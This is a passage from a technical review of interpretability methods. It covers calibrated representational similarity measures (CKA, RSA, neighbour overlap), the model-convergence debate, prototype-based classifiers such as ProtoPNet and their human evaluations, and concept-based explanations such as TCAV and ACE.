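For d = 1,024 and n = 1,025, r is 1 and CKA is about 0.5. Murphy and colleagues quote a slightly different approximation from earlier statistical work, which gives 0.4995 here. Gröger and colleagues describe the baseline as growing in proportion to d/n, which matches the formula when r is small. When r is large, the score levels off towards 1.

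By contrast, the expected overlap of 10 nearest neighbours for independent data doesn't depend on width, because two random sets of ten neighbours are equally unlikely to share members in a narrow space and in a wide one. Its exact value is k/(n − 1), which here is 10/1,024, or about 0.01. RSA's baseline also stayed near zero in the simulations by Gröger and colleagues.

A baseline that depends on width can create a trend out of nothing. Take 1,024 inputs and a vision model with 1,024 neurons in the chosen layer. The approximation that Murphy and colleagues quote also covers systems of different widths. It gives a chance level of 0.58 if the other model has 2,048 neurons and 0.67 if it has 8,192. Plotted against model size, these scores would look like convergence. (Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so they behave like random data with fewer neurons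 and their chance level is lower than this.)

Murphy and colleagues found the same problem in comparisons with the brain, where recordings are expensive and n is small. They compared two image classifiers with recordings from people looking at pictures, using 720 pictures for fMRI and 1,854 for MEG, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They also shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the brain response to a different one. For MEG, ordinary CKA was as high with the shuffled recordings as with the correctly ordered ones. For fMRI, it was only slightly higher with the correct order. A debiased version of CKA, which removes the contribution of each input's similarity to itself, was zero for the shuffled data. With the correct order, it showed a small positive alignment for fMRI and none for MEG.

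Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates scores further. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 possible pairs, and if a researcher reports only the highest score, part of it will be due to chance. Gröger and colleagues simulated models whose layers were independent random numbers, and the highest CKA was systematically larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

### Calibrating a score by shuffling

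The remedy that Gröger and colleagues propose is to measure the null baseline on the data at hand. They keep X fixed, shuffle the rows of Y so that the inputs no longer match, and compute the score again. They repeat this a few hundred times, and take as a threshold τ the value that about 95% of the scores fall below. The calibrated score is

s_cal = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

where s is the original score. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. Perfect agreement remains 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0.

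If the researcher reports the maximum score over all pairs of layers, each shuffled run must apply one shuffle to every layer of the second model, compute all the scores and keep the highest. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still leaves the result somewhat inflated.

Shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which is false if they come in groups, such as several questions about the same passage. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricting the shuffle in such cases, for instance to inputs within the same group. This also helps when comparing clusterings, because shuffling only within topics keeps any agreement about topic in the baseline. A score above the baseline then means that the two systems agree on distinctions finer than topic.

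### Are large models converging?

Calibration became important in a debate about whether all capable models are learning the same representation. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that they are, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Part of their evidence was that better language models, given captions, had representations more similar to those of vision models given the matching images.

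Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia and 204 pairs of models. For each measure they calculated how strongly the score rose with the language model's ability, expressed as a correlation:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Overlap of 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
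| Overlap of 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The apparent trend towards global convergence mostly disappeared, while the trend in shared neighbourhoods remained almost unchanged. The paper therefore proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are neighbours. Despite the weaker global trend, all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance, by both CKA and neighbour overlap.

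They also conclude that models don't converge on how far apart neighbours are. The evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a version of CKA that replaces dot products with exp(−dist²/2σ²), which is close to zero except for very near pairs. At the narrowest setting, σ = 0.1, they found no significant alignment for most pairs of models. But at that setting, two inputs 0.5 apart have a similarity of about 0.000004. If few inputs are closer than that, there is little to compare because the tables contain almost nothing except each input's similarity to itself.

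#### How local is the agreement?

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, dispute that shared neighbourhoods show detailed agreement. With only 1,024 items to choose from, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a car may be the other vehicles. With millions of items, a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two models can choose different neighbours even though both choices are sensible.

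With k = 10 nearest neighbours, the overlap between DINOv2, a vision model, and a language model with three billion parameters was 0.135 among 1,024 items and 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind didn't show this drop, so a larger collection doesn't necessarily lower the overlap. When k was kept at 1% of the collection's size, the overlap between image and text stayed stable as the collection grew, but for 15 million items that means a very broad neighbourhood of 150,000.

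Even the higher overlap, 0.135, is modest. The models share an average of 1.35 of each item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Koepke and colleagues also found that the link between overlap and the language model's ability weakened in a collection of a million items and levelled off for recent models.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of the drop to scale. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to the input, so comparing them tests finer distinctions. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' view that the models agree on broad categories and differ within them. One percent of the collection is the size of each cluster when the inputs are split into about 100 equal clusters. The results give some reason to expect a vision model and a language model to share groupings at that level, but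 much less reason with thousands of clusters.

#### Is global convergence ruled out?

Shi and colleagues also challenge the loss of the CKA trend, which they attribute to calibrating a maximum over layers. For example, suppose layer 10 of a model has a raw score of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.10, while layer 30 has a raw score of 0.45 and a chance level of 0.40. Calibrating the maximum compares layer 10's raw score with layer 30's chance level, which gives (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.17. Calibrating layer 10 by itself gives (0.50 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.44. If larger models have late layers with higher chance levels, their calibrated maximum can fall even though their best layer has become more similar to the other model.

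For LLaMA-1, an early family of language models from Meta, calibration changed a trend of 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models. When they fixed the layer at the middle or end of the network and prepared the vectors as Huh and colleagues had, the trend in calibrated CKA with language-model size kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right and is also a reason to report calibrated scores for fixed layers alongside the maximum.

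*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that CKA and neighbour overlap differ in more than scale, because CKA compares amounts and neighbour overlap compares relations. A fair test of global agreement would need a global measure of relations. The study uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and also reports convergence on this measure. But every such tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the image and text models that Shi and colleagues examined, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so a comparison meant to be global mostly measures local agreement.

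### When one property dominates the distances

Calibration removes similarity that arises by chance. It doesn't help when two systems really are similar in one respect and that similarity hides how they compare in all the others.

This happened in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues described at the start, where a network learned two properties of a list of 32 bits. The easy property was the value of one bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one for about 5%.

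The effect on distances is easy to work out. Suppose that the shares are exactly 50% and 5%, that each property is true of half the inputs, and that the two contribute independently. If the total variance is 1, the average squared distances are:

| Two inputs that differ in | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| Neither property | 0.9 |
| The hard property only | 1.1 |
| The easy property only | 2.9 |
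| Both properties | 3.1 |

Differing in the easy property adds 2 to the squared distance, while differing in the hard one adds 0.2. The correlation used in RSA depends on the squares of such differences, so the easy property, which has ten times the variance of the hard one, accounts for about 100 times as much variation in the table.

Lampinen and colleagues found that, by RSA, a network that computes both an easy and a hard property looked very similar to one that computes only the easy property, and very different from one that computes only the hard property. Networks trained on the same hard property didn't even look particularly similar to each other. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard properties looked less like one another than like networks trained on easy properties of the same bits. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order,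 position, and more* reports similar results with cosine distance, so the choice of distance doesn't explain them.

#### Where the imbalance comes from

One cause is that the network learns the easy property almost at once, and that property's variance keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear property through different intermediate steps, which spreads the property's variance over more patterns. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, the gap disappeared when the network was trained on the hard property first and the analysis counted every pattern of the four relevant bits. That analysis requires already knowing which inputs the property depends on.

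Among equally difficult properties, those present in 10% of the training examples also received less variance than those present in half of them. Easier properties didn't always receive more variance. Residual networks, a common type of image model, represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour first. In images with three objects, they represented colour more strongly. So a researcher can't infer a property's difficulty, or its importance to the output, from its share of the variance.

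Giving every direction equal weight, as CCA does, is one possible solution, but it would amplify the noise in directions that can't affect the output. Lampinen and colleagues point out that only two dimensions of this network's last hidden layer can affect its two outputs.

#### What similarity analysis can still tell us

As Lampinen and colleagues point out, the high RSA scores are accurate. The network that computes two properties resembles the network that computes only the easy one because they share a computation, but it would be wrong to conclude that all their computations are the same.

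Interventions can support such a finding. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* took the difference between the average vectors for inputs with and without a property, then added or subtracted multiples of it. Along the easy property's direction, this could reverse the network's answer about that property for every input without changing its answers about the hard one. The same worked for the hard property, except when the changes were very large, and a smaller change was enough to reverse the answer. The hard property's direction had a tenth of the variance but controlled its own output just as completely, so variance is a poor guide to causal importance.

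But an intervention tests only a direction that someone has already found. If RSA or clustering draws attention to the easy property, confirming its causal role won't reveal the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of the system's behaviour. In their network, a researcher who did this would notice that half of the outputs remained unexplained and keep looking. This is much harder to do with a language model, because nobody has a complete list of what it can do.

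### When similar networks should have similar representations

Two networks can also get a low similarity score while solving a task in the same way. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) wanted to train networks to find new solutions to a task, and considered penalising similarity to a reference network. They show that a network could satisfy this penalty by keeping a version of the reference solution in one part of its activity and filling the remaining dimensions with activity unrelated to the task. This can bring both RSA and CKA arbitrarily close to zero.

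They instead penalised how well a linear map from the new network's activity could predict the reference network's activity. A new network containing a hidden copy of the old solution would still predict that activity well, so it would still be penalised. The same test is useful for comparing any two models, and it should be run in both directions, because a large representation can sometimes predict a small one but not vice versa.

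For linear networks, Braun and colleagues show exactly when RSA reflects function. If only the function constrains the representations, the RSA score between two networks that compute it varies unpredictably from one solution to another. The score is stable only under constraints that force a single similarity table. Even then, different constraints can produce different tables for the same function.

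Yamins and Nayebi offer a theory of when such constraints arise in nonlinear networks. They distinguish weak alignment, in which a linear map plus a shift turns one layer's values into the other's, from strong alignment, in which individual neurons match up to scaling. Their first theorem is that weak alignment in two consecutive layers implies strong alignment in the earlier one, for every neuron the task uses. For ReLU networks, the argument relies on the function's bend at zero. Each neuron in use puts a bend in the next layer's response at the point where its input crosses zero, and a linear map can't remove a bend. If linear maps match the two networks both before and after the ReLU, the bends must be in the same places, so the neurons must match.

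A second theorem extends this to earlier layers. If two networks are weakly aligned at a late layer and have no redundant neurons, their earlier layers are also aligned, except in cases that random weights would almost never produce. On this view, hard tasks have few different solutions, so networks that solve them without redundant neurons should resemble each other.

The theory assumes that real networks are minimal in this sense and that training doesn't steer them towards the rare exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi leave both assumptions for future work. Qian and Pehlevan's results are a reason for caution about simpler tasks. They trained 40 recurrent networks in the ordinary way to add up one of two noisy signals, with a cue indicating which one. All 40 found the same solution, in which activity moves along a line as the total changes. Networks trained with the similarity penalty solved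 the task with oscillating activity instead. So independently trained networks may agree because the training method favours one solution, even if others exist.

Yamins and Nayebi's theory implies strong alignment inside transformers' MLP and attention modules but only weak alignment in the residual stream. A linear map can stretch the space, so two residual streams could meet the theory's conditions and still have low RSA and CKA scores. Yamins and Nayebi predict that linear predictability tracks behaviour better than raw RSA or CKA does among networks that perform well. An earlier comparison found the opposite, but it included many networks with random filters and poor performance, to which the theory doesn't apply.

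## Explaining a decision by similar examples

Similarity between inputs can also help explain a single output. If a network labels a photograph "basketball", a researcher can show which stored examples have similar internal representations. The simplest way is to find these examples using a network that is already trained. A more ambitious way is to build the comparison into the classifier, so that similarity to the examples determines the output.

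### Looking up neighbours in a trained network

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, run all the training inputs through a trained classifier and save their activation vectors at every layer. For a new input x, they find the k training inputs with the most similar vectors at each layer, using cosine similarity, and collect the labels of these neighbours. In their experiments k was 75. For each possible label j they then compute

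α(x, j) = the number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j

A high α means that the training data give little support to the label. To judge whether α is high, the method computes the same count for each input in a calibration set of labelled inputs not used in training. The label's p-value is the share of calibration inputs with a count at least as high as α. The method predicts the label with the largest p-value and reports that value as the prediction's credibility.

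Suppose a network has three layers, k is 5, and the input is a handwritten digit. Of its 15 neighbours, 12 are 4s and three are 9s, so α, the number of neighbours with a different label, is 3 for the label 4 and 12 for the label 9. If 40 of 100 calibration digits have an α of 3 or more and two have an α of 12 or more, the method predicts a 4 with a credibility of 0.40. This credibility is the fraction of calibration digits with at least as many mismatched neighbours, not the probability that the prediction is right.

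On three image datasets, predicting from neighbours was about as accurate as using the network's own output. Credibility was more useful for inputs unlike anything in the training data. When Papernot and McDaniel gave a digit classifier pictures of letters, credibility averaged 6%, while the network's own probability for its chosen digit averaged 33%. The two scales aren't directly comparable, because the highest of ten probabilities can't be below 10%, while credibility can be zero.

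One can explain a prediction by showing the training examples whose internal representations are closest to the input's. Earlier researchers had found that a popular image classifier labelled a picture of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and had taken this as a sign of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten basketball images in the training set that were closest to this picture in the last hidden layer. The images showed seven black and three white players, often with a ball of similar colour in the air. When the researchers cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest training images showed white tennis players on green backgrounds.

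The neighbours suggested that the ball mattered, but cropping the picture gave better evidence because it changed the classifier's output. The neighbours alone can't separate the ball's effect from that of the players' skin colour, clothes or pose, all of which Papernot and McDaniel noticed as possible similarities. The classifier also didn't use these neighbouring images when it made its prediction. They show what the picture was close to, which may or may not explain its label.

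### Building the comparison into the classifier

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed a classifier that has to use the comparison. Their prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, identifies 200 species of bird. A convolutional network first turns the image into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, each of which represents one patch. ProtoPNet then measures the distance d from every patch vector to each of 2,000 prototypes, ten per species, and converts it into a similarity score:

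s = log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. For each prototype, ProtoPNet keeps only the score of the best-matching patch. A final layer then computes a weighted sum of the 2,000 scores for each species, using learned weights, and a softmax turns the sums into probabilities.

#### A small classification

Suppose there are only two species, each with a head prototype and a wing prototype, and that patch vectors have two entries. A photograph has three patches: a head at (0.9, 0.1), a wing at (0.2, 0.8) and some background at (0, 0). With ε = 0.0001, the scores are:

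| Prototype | Vector | Closest patch | d² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker head | (0.9, 0.2) | Head | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Woodpecker wing | (0.2, 0.6) | Wing | 0.04 | 3.26 |
| Sparrow head | (0.5, 0.1) | Head | 0.16 | 1.98 |
| Sparrow wing | (0.7, 0.8) | Wing | 0.25 | 1.61 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the woodpecker total is 7.86 and the sparrow total is 3.59. The softmax gives the woodpecker a probability of about 99%. The explanation is the table with pictures in place of the vectors. The pictures show that this head looks like that woodpecker's head, and this wing looks like that woodpecker's wing.

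#### Where the prototypes come from

ProtoPNet's training first adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together. It penalises wrong answers, pulls at least one patch of every image towards a prototype of the correct species, and pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of other species. This training is designed to create groups, whereas the clustering methods described earlier look for groups in networks that were not trained to form them.

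At this stage a prototype is a vector with no corresponding picture. ProtoPNet therefore uses a step called projection to replace each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of the same species. If training had left the woodpecker head prototype at (0.9, 0.3) and the nearest such patch was at (0.9, 0.2), the prototype would move there, and its score in the example would rise from 3.26 to 4.61. After projection a prototype is a real activation vector, like the exemplars in exemplar partitioning, and a rectangle cut from its training image can illustrate it. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such small moves can't change a correct prediction that the model made by a wide enough margin. A last round of training adjusts the final weights and pushes those between a prototype and other species towards zero.

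Across six base networks, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and with two of them it was more accurate.

Unlike looked-up neighbours, the similarity scores in a ProtoPNet explanation are used in the decision, because the classifier adds them up. But the scores are computed from patch vectors, and the explanation doesn't show how the convolutional network produced those vectors. "This looks like that" is therefore a good explanation only if patches with similar vectors also look similar to people.

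### Whether the parts look alike

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this in both directions. They first looked for patches that the network treats as similar but that look different to people. They added noise too faint for people to notice to correctly classified photographs in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. The prototype then matched the bird's stomach, in one example with a higher score than the head had received, and the classification was still correct.

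Their other experiment looked for patches that appear the same but don't match. They applied strong JPEG compression to the training images of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if a dataset came from two sources. They showed the classifier compressed and uncompressed copies of the same test image. The copies look almost identical to a person, but the similarity scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed copy. The network had partly learned to recognise compression artefacts, but its explanations still pointed to parts of a bird.

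The stomach result depends on noise designed to cause it, and most neural networks are vulnerable to such noise. The JPEG result is more worrying in practice because it requires no attack. Hoffmann and colleagues mention medical imaging, where users couldn't easily tell that an explanation was wrong. They present their work as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general. Training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

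#### Asking people

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) asked online workers about images with no added noise. They compared ProtoPNet with several successors on birds, cars, and a set of dogs, cats and similar animals. The successors included TesNet, which gives each class its own set of perpendicular directions; ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree; and ProtoPool, which lets classes share prototypes.

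The workers judged whether a prototype by itself showed a relevant part of the animal or car, and whether a prototype and the patch it matched showed similar things. In a third task, they saw the ten strongest matches for an image and guessed the classifier's decision.

| Method | Prototype acceptable | Match judged close | Decision guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
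| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

No method in the study scored higher than TesNet's 43% on matches, even though the researchers used the prototypes that mattered most to each decision. So a prototype can clearly show a bird's wing and still match something people don't think resembles it.

The 43% figure may be somewhat too low. Workers saw two matches at a time and could choose either, both or neither, but they were also told to pick the closer match. Someone who found both reasonable might have picked only the closer one.

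The 96% for ProtoPNet, however, is less impressive than it looks. Each match came with a class number and a confidence level, so workers could often guess the decision from the most common class number without looking at the pictures. The result shows that people can follow how ProtoPNet adds up its evidence, but not that the evidence makes sense to them.

#### Birds and cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, showed that a bird classifier can work with prototypes unrelated to birds. They used ProtoViT, a successor to ProtoPNet built on a vision transformer, with patches of car photographs as its prototypes. It identified bird species with 83.6% and 85.7% accuracy on two base networks, compared with 86.1% and 87.2% with bird prototypes. On a third, smaller network, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 77.8%. In one explanation, the most important evidence for a seabird called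 the least auklet was that its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

You can locate a person on a map from their distances to any three landmarks that aren't in a line. Similarly, a bird's distances to car patches can carry enough information for the final layer to identify the bird. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the prototypes are meaningful. Prototypes from ordinary training may be less arbitrary than the car patches, but a user who sees a plausible match can't easily tell. Baniecki and Biecek warn that people tend to find some resemblance between any two patches they see.

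### Better locations and named similarities

Some defenders of prototypes argue that the problem is partly how the explanations are drawn. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 map of scores to the size of the image and draws a rectangle around the highest values. Davoodi and colleagues found cases where the high values lay on the background but the rectangle also included the bird, so in their study they outlined the high values directly. More fundamentally, each vector in the grid can depend on pixels well outside its own patch.

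*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, describes two remedies. ProtoPFaith divides a similarity score among the image's pixels using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit. The other trains the model so that a match looks the same when everything except the matched part is hidden.

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) makes prototypes compete for each cell of the grid and takes each prototype's score from a single cell. It describes the corresponding patch as the exact evidence for the prototype's contribution. The score does come from only that cell, but the cell's vector may still contain information from elsewhere in the image. OPAL's prototypes are also directions fixed before training, so its explanations show where the evidence is but don't compare it to a stored example.

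Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Patches*, blame the fixed size of the patches. Their model learns larger regions, such as a car's grille or a bird's wing, then clusters the vectors for each part within each class and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. This should help when a meaningful part is bigger than one patch, but two vectors may still be similar for reasons that aren't visible.

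Identifying which visual properties make images similar addresses that problem more directly. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) changes one visual property of an image at a time, such as its colour, and measures how much the similarity score drops. This can show that two patches match because of their colour, despite their different shapes. LucidPPN, another model in the survey, instead learns colour separately from shape and texture. Both approaches can identify only properties their designers thought of. A test for colour and shape would not have identified the JPEG artefacts, although a high similarity score that neither property explained might have raised suspicion.

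People can also correct a prototype that mixes several things. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users look at the patches that match a prototype and say whether they fall into two distinct groups. If so, they sort the patches and the system splits the prototype in two. Users then judge whether each new group is more consistent than the original.

### Measuring alignment

Human studies are expensive, so most papers use automatic measures. *ProtoQuant* (2026) defines several. Purity is the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that show the same annotated part, such as a wing. Three others alter the image outside the highlighted region and record how far the highlighted box moves, how much the prototype's score falls, and how many prototypes of other classes overtake it. If the highlighted patch is the evidence, all three changes should be small.

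High purity would not rule out the JPEG problem, because purity only measures whether a prototype's matches fall on the same part. A prototype could match a head every time and still get much of its score from compression artefacts on the head.

The same name can also refer to different measures. The survey by Elhadri and colleagues uses "consistency" for how well a model's explanations agree across different images, while *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) uses it for whether the same input gets the same explanation in different runs, so the scores can't be compared. The survey also found no agreement in the field on which measures to use. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) offers software for 22 measures, 13 of them new, which makes it easier to apply the same ones to every model.

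*Engram Memory Network* (2026) tests whether a prototype resembles the particular input or only its class. The models learned only the broad classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small images, and the test checked whether the closest prototype also belonged to the input's hidden subclass. It did 39.9% of the time for the new model and 19.5% for the best earlier model. Each broad class has five subclasses, so a model that always got the broad class right and then picked one of that class's prototypes at random would score about 20%. This is a stricter baseline than the paper's chance level of 1%, which is based on all 100 subclasses. Compared with the 20% baseline, the earlier model's prototypes showed no sign of matching the particular input, while the new model did about twice as well as chance.

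Engram Memory Network's prototypes were also on average 17% closer to the input than the best earlier model's, according to two automatic measures of visual similarity that roughly track human judgment. The researchers say they would have preferred to ask people, but that it wasn't feasible.

*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) adds prototypes to a vision model without retraining it. It assigns each location in an image exactly one of 1,024 prototypes, and uses at most 16 per image. A second code records how the part differs from its prototype, such as which type of wheel it is. This resembles a mixture of factor analyzers, which also describes a vector by a region and an offset within it. A classifier that used only these codes was nearly as accurate as one that used the original model's vectors, scoring 83.2% rather than 83.4% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes.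 The prototypes can also follow parts across classes. In a test of whether the codes could find the same body part in photographs of other birds, DisParQ beat similar methods by up to 5.9 percentage points.

Some prototype models, including PIP-Net, another successor to ProtoPNet, are also meant to abstain when an input matches none of their prototypes. But when Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Net on skin lesions or bone X-rays and gave it photographs of birds, it treated about 65% of them as the kind of image it was trained on and never abstained.

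### Prototypes for language models

Only two of the 53 papers in the survey by Elhadri and colleagues dealt with text alone, but *Prototype Language Models* (2026) builds prototypes into general language models. It introduces PRISM, which forms each prediction as a weighted mixture of a few prototypes. The weights can't be negative, so prototypes can only add evidence. Training ties each prototype to a group of similar training examples, so a user can trace a prediction back to text the model learned from. The models had up to 1.6 billion parameters, and their average scores were sometimes higher than those of ordinary models of the same size and at most 2.5 percentage points lower.

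Suppressing selected prototypes in PRISM removed particular behaviours without further training or a measurable loss in text quality, which is good evidence that the model uses those prototypes. This test does not measure whether people would see why a training passage resembles the current text, which is where image prototypes have done worst. PRISM is also small by current standards, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that it operates at a much smaller scale than Steerling, a language model that uses over 100,000 concepts instead of prototypes.

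*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) uses "prototype" in a different sense, for learned vectors that replace attention as the way information passes between tokens. Some came to represent concepts that people can name, such as "woman", and the design offers a way to edit the model's behaviour. But these vectors don't stand for particular training examples, so they can't provide a similar case to justify an output.

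## Finding and naming the concepts in a layer

A set of similar inputs does not by itself establish what the inputs have in common or whether the network uses it. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, defines a concept as a description, in terms people understand, of something a model has learned to represent. To find concepts, a researcher can either name a property and look for it in the activations, or group the activations and then name the groups.

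### Starting from a name

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with a concept that a person has already named. To find out whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a person collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activation vectors at one layer. The concept activation vector (CAV), written v, is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points to the striped side.

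The next step is to work out how a small move along v would change the network's score for zebra. For an image x with activation vector a, the sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

where h is the zebra score as a function of the activation vector, and its gradient ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each coordinate. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra images with a positive sensitivity.

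Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradients for three zebra photographs are (2, 1), (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5). The sensitivities are 2.0, 0.2 and −0.2. Two of the three are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3. The first sensitivity is ten times the second, but both count equally toward the score.

Even a random set of pictures produces a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore train each concept's CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5. They rejected "dotted" on this test, although it had scored highly for zebras at one layer.

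They also tested TCAV on a case where they knew the answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them, and varied how often the captions were wrong. A network that still recognised photographs without captions must have relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this check. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, while for cucumbers this varied between networks. Fifty people tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

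### How far the examples decide the answer

A CAV depends on the example pictures as well as on the network. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) gives cases in which a concept's TCAV score crossed the chance level when the concept appeared at the edges of those pictures instead of the middle. This can happen because a convolutional layer has separate entries for each location in the image, so a direction learned from stripes in one place may not apply to stripes in another.

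The results also depend on the random reference pictures. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that with N of these pictures, the variance of the sensitivities shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the variance of the TCAV score may not shrink at all. If an image's true sensitivity is zero, even a little remaining noise determines its measured sign. Averaging over several independent runs does reduce the score's variance.

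The best direction for detecting a concept can also differ from the direction in which the concept moves the vector. Suppose stripes raise neuron 1, and brightness raises neurons 1 and 2 equally. A good stripe detector subtracts neuron 2 from neuron 1 to cancel the brightness, so its direction is (1, −1), whereas adding stripes to a picture moves its vector along (1, 0). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an alternative, the pattern CAV, which divides the covariance between activation vectors and concept labels by the variance of the labels. With yes-or-no labels, this is the centroid of the pictures with the concept minus the centroid of those without. If both sets are equally bright on average, it gives the direction (1, 0).

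Neither version works well when the concept is correlated with something else in the test data. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs that lacked one artefact, an artificial microscope lens. They then added the lens to melanoma pictures in nine test sets, where its correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The classifier can't have learned to rely on the lens, but a linear probe still gave the lens up to 12% of the total importance. An equal split among the 18 artefacts and classes would give each 5.6%. The scores from ordinary CAVs and from a covariance-based version also stayed high. In a similar test with a timestamp, the ordinary CAV score varied between 0.5% and 11% across test sets, although the network was the same.

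ICON, Rane and colleagues' method, measures how much of a layer's variance each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class. By this measure, the lens explained less than 1% of the variance in each of the last two layers. In simulations with known answers, ICON's error in the layer before the output was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. This improvement helps rule out false alarms, but a low share of variance doesn't prove that a concept is unimportant, as the hard property in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment showed.

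A simpler precaution is to take all the examples from one class, as the reproducibility study recommends. If every example is a melanoma, those with a lens and those without can't differ in diagnosis.

### Letting clusters suggest the concepts

TCAV can answer only the questions someone thinks to ask. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, use clustering to find candidates. Their method, ACE, works on one class at a time:

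1. Cut 50 images of the class into segments at three levels of detail, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image.
2. Resize each segment to fill the classifier's input, and record its activation vector at a late layer.
3. Run k-means with k = 25 and keep the 40 segments nearest each centroid. Drop clusters that are very small or draw on only a few images.
4. Use each remaining cluster as the examples for a CAV and compute its TCAV score.

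For basketball, the most important cluster showed the players' jerseys, which few people would have thought to test for, rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they looked at, so jerseys were a useful cue for the classifier.

They also tested the concepts by changing the images. Removing the five most important concepts made the classifier wrong on over 80% of the images it had got right. In another test, they scattered segments from a class's four most important concepts over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the classifier still chose the right class more than 80% of the time. These tests are better evidence than the TCAV scores that the classifier uses the concepts, because they change the classifier's input.

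Thirty people picked the odd one out of six segments correctly 99% of the time, slightly more often than with concepts that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less on names. When asked to describe a concept in one word, 56% of them on average gave the most common word or a synonym.

Davoodi and colleagues included ACE in their study of prototypes and got much worse results. Workers found 53% of its patches acceptable as evidence for the animal or car, and judged only 31% of pairs from the same concept to be similar. The studies used different images and networks, but the different questions they asked workers probably matter too. Finding an odd one out requires only that five segments resemble each other more than they resemble the sixth. ACE also discards most segments, keeping at most 1,000 of the roughly 7,250 from each class.

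ACE's results depend less on the method used to compute the CAVs. *FastCAV* (2025) replaces the usual linear classifier with a faster calculation and reports that TCAV and ACE each give similar explanations with either method.

### A direction or a region

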